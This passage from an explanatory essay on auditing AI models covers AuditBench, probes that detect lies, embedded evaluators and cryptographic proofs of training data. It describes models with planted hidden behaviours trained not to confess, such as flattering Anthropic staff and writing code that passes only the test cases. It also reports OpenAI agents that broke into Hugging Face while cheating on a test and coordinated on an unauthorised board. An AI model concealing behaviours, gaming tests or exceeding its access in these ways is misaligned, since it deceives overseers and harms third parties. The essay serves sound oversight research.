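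The versions differed in their training. The team planted the behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, an approach inspired by the 2025 game. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder method that showed it discreet answers or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

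| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| A tool that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A tool that supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Records of another program's tests | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

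The three best tools all used black-box access and a helper model that wrote varied prompts. Without the helper, they were no better than ordinary chat. Commercial chat services often don't allow all of these techniques, so a customer may have less black-box access than the agent did.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stricter training, they made the agent slightly worse on average. The stronger results for black-box tools suggest that assessors need good methods for using what they can see. They do not show that access to a model's internals is useless, since someone with the weights can use black-box tools too.

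In one case, the agent in effect recovered a clue from the training data by questioning the model. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. It then used a tool that had the models write the user's side of a conversation. They produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in the training examples had, so the agent tested how the models treated employees of different companies. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

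A clue does not always lead an assessor to the answer. Another behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A white-box tool pointed to programming competitions and the format of their test data, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Agents given the other program's test records often pursued that program's hypotheses instead of exploring for themselves. A human inspector with a huge training set could easily make the same mistakes.

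AuditBench also shows that the training procedure can affect how easily an assessor finds problems. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confessing. Both groups had the same starting model and planted behaviours. An assessor who finds nothing wrong should be less reassured if the training method makes problems harder to find, but can't know whether it does without information about the training.

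These models are easier to audit than commercial ones in some respects, because researchers planted each behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, which can leave clear traces inside a model. A behaviour that develops over months of commercial training may be harder to spot.

### What queries and computing power can replace

Goyal, Cen and Ho studied whether auditors can make up for limited access with other resources. They varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries (which they call "data") and computing power. None of their auditors saw any training data, so the study does not measure how much seeing it would help.

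Their auditors were small neural networks, called probes, which learned each task from solved examples. Computing power meant the size of the probe.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With the larger probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap is defined by the outputs. Someone checking a hiring tool for unequal selection rates should probably ask for more queries before the parameters.

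The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The team used 1,500 small models and scored the probe by its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the probe's average by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retained information about the input that later layers had lost. An auditor who sees only predictions therefore has to trust the developer to pass on the system's real answers.

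The third task used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each had to say whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to lie, and the probe had to identify the lies. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer.

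More queries therefore made up for some of the missing access, but usually not all of it. How much they helped also varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule about access based on tests of one model might be wrong for another.

The probes were much worse at recognising unfamiliar lies, which matters because a real auditor would not know in advance what kind of lie to expect. With full access and the most examples, their scores averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it would give under neutral conditions, the scores for two models fell to about 0.5. Training on more examples of one kind of lie often made a probe slightly worse at detecting others, perhaps because it became too specialised.

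Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits. The first two used tiny models with invented data. The charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so an auditor can expect somewhat worse results. They suggest that others could use the same approach to study access to training data, internal documents and records of how people use a system.

AuditBench would be a good place to start, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the training data for their models but did not give the data to the agent. Giving the agent only the planted examples would make the test too easy, since half of the conversations in each set demonstrate the behaviour. Researchers could hide the examples among millions of ordinary documents and compare four groups of agents: one with only black-box access, one with the data as well, one with the weights as well, and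 one with all three. That would separate the effect of having the data from the effect of having the weights, since the successful team in the 2025 game had both.

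## How secret training data can be inspected without being released

The AuditBench team could release its training data because nobody needed to protect it. An air force can't do the same with its satellite pictures, and most AI companies are unwilling to with their own data. An inspector can still learn a great deal from data without taking a copy away, although people often argue as if either inspection or secrecy had to be given up. How much the inspector learns depends on the arrangement, and every arrangement leaves something the inspector has to take on trust.

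### Inspectors with a security clearance

The oldest solution is to send an inspector who already has security clearance. Article 78(3) of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop themselves. If a police force builds its own face-recognition system, for example, the technical documentation stays on the force's premises. The market surveillance authority can demand immediate access to the documentation or a copy, but only its staff with the appropriate clearance may read either.

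The documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the force selected, labelled and cleaned them. Article 78(3) does not mention the data sets themselves, but the authority can also examine them under its general right in Article 74. An inspector with security clearance could therefore read that the pictures came from police custody, then count how many show women. This has probably never happened, because the duties for such systems do not apply until December 2027. The inspector will often work for a data protection authority, which may have few people who both hold a clearance and understand machine learning.

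Intelligence agencies are outside the Act, but several countries have inspectors for them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how MI5, MI6 and GCHQ intercept messages and hold large sets of personal data. Agency staff must by law give the Commissioner's office the information it asks for. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules on data sets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly so that the agencies could train machine-learning systems on them. Judges in the Commissioner's office must approve the categories of data, so the office has some control over what an agency may use for training. The public does not know whether the office's inspectors have examined what a model learned from such data.

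Inspectors with a clearance and a legal right to look can still miss a problem. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held intercepted material from late 2014 to 2019, in systems that did not meet the rules on reviewing and deleting it. The Commissioner's office opened in 2017 but learned of the problem only in February 2019, when MI5 reported it. An inspector of training data would also depend on what the agency disclosed, because a visitor can't easily tell whether they have been shown all the files.

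### Six days at OpenAI

AI companies usually decide which outsiders to admit. The best-documented visit followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on an unauthorised message board. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and checked what they could by hand. Goyal and colleagues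 point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

But METR could not examine most of the agents' training. Earlier incidents during training were outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used the main model. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined in, but METR could not follow this up because it was out of scope. The investigators could describe in detail how about 1,200 agents came to work together, but could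 not establish why the models were so inclined to do so. A month earlier, METR had published a proposal on the access such investigations need. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it calls for studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour under investigation.

The investigators tested whether OpenAI had shown them everything relevant by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An inspector of training data could similarly check that each page in a web crawler's logs appears either in the training files or in the list of pages the developer threw out. But the company supplies both the logs and the records they are checked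 against, so the check would miss anything the company had removed from both.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, first to clarify how it had assembled the data and later to give them a more complete set. METR admits that it considered how a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions on drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

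### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators could inspect training as it happens, before anyone knows which questions about it will matter.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

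It is less clear whether METR's access includes the training data. Tom's Guide reports that embedded evaluators will be able to observe training and examine how the company builds its models, but NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Losing access to the architecture probably wouldn't hinder an investigator much, since it explains few of a model's learned habits. Customer data could matter more, because Anthropic trains on some consumers' chats if their settings allow it. If those chats count as customer data, METR can't read the part of the training set most likely to reward flattery.

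OpenAI is more explicit about training data but has made a narrower offer. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that the four organisations will get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These resources include training data, source code and saved copies of models. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

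Apollo's part is the closest any developer has come to letting outsiders check its training procedure. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigators. One claim the Apollo team will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to accept OpenAI's written assurance on a similar point. Apollo is due to see relevant training data, records of changes to the training, and copies of models saved during it, which it could use to test whether the rewards favoured deception.

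OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions. A reader may therefore get a conclusion, a note that the evidence is secret, and Apollo's assurance that it is good. The agreements are too new to have produced findings.

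This remains voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should serve as its embedded evaluator. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see a lot and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. For training data, the embedded evaluators would probably learn more, because independence is of little use to an auditor who has no access to the files.

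### Sending questions to the data

An inspector can sometimes examine data without seeing it. In a secure computing environment, the files stay on a machine their holder controls. The inspector writes a program using invented records with the same layout as the real ones, then sends it to the holder, who reads it, runs it on the real data and releases only the result. An inspector could have discovered the main problem in the X-ray study from just two numbers, the rates of pneumonia at two hospitals.

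Medical researchers already work this way on a large scale. OpenSAFELY, a British platform, runs researchers' programs on the records of English patients. One of its first studies, in 2020, examined which of 17 million adults were most likely to die of COVID-19, and the researchers never received a copy of the records.

In a pilot with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, evaluators used OpenMined's free software PySyft to investigate how much harmful material a language model had been able to learn from. The training data was not public and was stored on EleutherAI's machines. The aim was more to demonstrate the method than to judge the model. Because EleutherAI took part willingly, the pilot can't show how many questions a company would approve if the answers might embarrass it.

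In 2024, as part of a copyright dispute, OpenAI let lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers search its training data on machines it provided. The lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased some of their work from one machine. Most of it could be recovered, but without the folder structure and file names they needed to show where the articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the lawyers had requested. The episode shows that outsiders can search a leading developer's training data without publishing it, but that they depend heavily on the people who run the machines.

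An inspector can learn secrets from answers about the data even if the files stay with their holder. Suppose an inspector asks how many patients in a training set had pneumonia and gets 413, then asks for the number among patients under 100 and gets 412. If only one patient was 100 or older, the inspector now knows that patient's diagnosis. The holder can refuse to report small groups, limit the number of questions or add a little random error to each answer, but these precautions make it harder to investigate rare things, such as a few planted documents. This method would also miss the inverted X-ray images, because nobody would have written a program to look for them. A person would have to view a sample on a screen in a secure room.

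Inspectors may also have secrets, because a list of search terms shows the company what they suspect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that external evaluations must protect both sides, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to do so. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement of which program ran, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the company's account. But in 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign such statements from Intel server chips. They needed physical access to the machine, which the company holding the data always has.

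Attribution could work in the same way. An auditor would submit a chatbot's wrong answer, and the company would run the calculation and return the likely sources. Cheng and colleagues suggest that companies could permit this for selected training examples, or name the sources without showing the text. They expect most companies to keep such tools private, and no leading developer appears to offer them to auditors. The weakness is that the company chooses which examples to include. If it leaves out the data that caused the error, the calculation will rank some other example first, and the auditor will have no way to know.

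### A fingerprint of the training data

None of these arrangements proves that the data being inspected is the data the model was trained on. A company could remove its medical files from a copy of the training set, put that copy in the secure room and answer every question about it truthfully. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to solve this problem, and they call the task proof-of-training-data.

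A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single letter in the file changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its training set without revealing the data. If the developer later shows an inspector a different set, its hash will not match the published one.

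So far this proves only that the developer had those files. To tie them to the model, Choi and colleagues use the fingerprint to control the training:

1. The developer hashes every training example, joins the results together with a number r of its choice, and hashes them again. This gives the seed s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r), where H is the hash function, each d is an example and ∘ means joining end to end.
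2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which training uses the examples.
3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint.
4. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, recalculates the seed, and checks that the starting parameters and the order follow from it.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint really came from the examples assigned to that part of the run.

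The last step works because a model predicts a text unusually well for a short time after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as M = (average error on texts kept out of training) − (error on this text). If the errors are 3.2 and 2.9, M is 0.3. If the run was reported honestly, M tends to jump at the checkpoint just after the model has trained on the text. The verifier can look for these jumps in a sample of 1% of the data.

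If the developer removes the medical files before the inspection, the smaller data set produces a different seed and therefore a different order. The checkpoints still show jumps in the old order, which contradicts the developer's account. Inventing new checkpoints does not help, because they would lack the right jumps. The verifier can also repeat part of the training from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

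These tests need as little as 1.3% of the computing used in training, not counting any parts of the training that are repeated. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tried the memory test on published checkpoints of other models, the largest with one billion parameters.

The method is much weaker against a developer that trains on everything it declares plus some undeclared data. The seed and the jumps are then all correct, and the verifier can't test for texts it has never seen. Large additions concentrated in one part of the run made the parameters move suspiciously far, but smaller ones might show up only if the verifier repeated a part that contained them. The GPT-2 run had 18 parts, so repeating two at random would take about 11% of the original computation. The verifier would hit at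 least one altered part about 76% of the time if the developer had added data to nine parts, but only 11% of the time if it had added data to one. Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect a planted backdoor.

It also does not cover reinforcement learning, because a model that learns from its own attempts produces its data during training, so nobody can hash the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this problem as unsolved. The gap is serious because the goblins in OpenAI's models came largely from a reward.

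A developer also cannot apply the whole method to a model it has already trained, because the fingerprint has to set the starting point for training. For such models, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to estimate whether it was trained on a given text. This needs only black-box access, but Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such methods were barely better than guessing in most of their tests on language models.

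### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software meant to catch added data as well. It runs alongside the training and keeps a signed record of every step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data used and of the model before and after the step, and is linked to the previous entry, so the developer can't alter the middle of the record unnoticed. The software also immediately repeats randomly chosen steps to check whether the declared data produce the recorded result.

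They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory, so a 60-day run could take about 11 days longer. They measured these increases over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a full pretraining run. By repeating 1% of the training steps, they caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace data in amounts that earlier research suggests could corrupt a model.

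In those tests the altered data were spread evenly through the run, but the chance of discovery depends on how many steps the cheating affects. If a developer hid 250 malicious documents in 250 different steps, checking 1% of steps would catch at least one about 92% of the time, compared with 1% of the time if all the documents were in one step. An attacker would have to find out whether the documents still worked when concentrated in one step.

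The verifier also has to trust the recording software, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble part of it to make it hard to alter, and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for their proposed use, in which academics compete on a public leaderboard. It is less safe when the developer is a government with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat, and researchers have broken software protected in similar ways.

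### Proofs that show nothing but the answer

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, the parameters and the code and will keep them safe. Their proof therefore suits a cleared inspector, or an isolated computer that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for either. *ZKBoost* (2026) explains that, for models built from decision trees, a valid proof of training shows that the developer knows a data set from which the stated procedure produces the model.

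*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and parameters and proves that the data produced the parameters. Auditors can later request calculations on the data and parameters. In principle, a company could prove how much the pneumonia rates at its two hospitals differed without showing anyone a single record.

For large models, the obstacle is the time a proof takes. Liu and Sharma cite a method that needs just under a second to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 70 billion parameters could need nearly two hours for each step, and about 22 years for a run of 100,000 steps. Proving fine-tuning is more realistic, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural place to start when only a small add-on changes and the underlying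 model stays fixed. This could suit an agency that fine-tunes an open-weight model on secret reports.

Some of these proofs certify much less than their name suggests, so a buyer should read them carefully. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes one kind of "proof of training" that shows only that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the public part of the statement covers the model's design, the training objective, the test texts, a commitment to the parameters and the score. This kind of proof takes less computation because the work does not grow with the number of training steps, but it does not show which data the developer used.

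### The right data can still be bad data

A fingerprint is most useful when someone then inspects the files behind it. The air force with the launcher program could hash its pictures in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one string is left. It would publish that string before training and use it to set the seed. Later, a cleared inspector could choose pictures at random, and the air force could prove that each belongs to the set without handing over the rest. For a set of 3.2 billion files, each proof needs only 32 short strings. If the inspector finds almost no snow in the chosen pictures, nobody can later claim that the real training set had plenty.

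A hash identifies a file but does not show whether its contents are true, representative or lawfully obtained. It would be just as valid if every launcher had the wrong label. The X-ray archive from the two hospitals would have passed every test that Choi and colleagues propose, because the network did learn from those images. The proof would have ruled out a cleaned copy of the archive, but someone would still have had to compare the two hospitals' pneumonia rates.

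A developer could also train one model on files it does not want to declare, use that model to write training examples, and train the product on those. It could then honestly prove which examples the product learned from without disclosing the original files. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a trait can sometimes pass between models this way through lists of numbers. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover whether the research model might have contributed to OpenAI's products, for instance by writing training data for them. To trace such a contribution, an inspector would also need a record of which model wrote the examples and a fingerprint of that model's training data.
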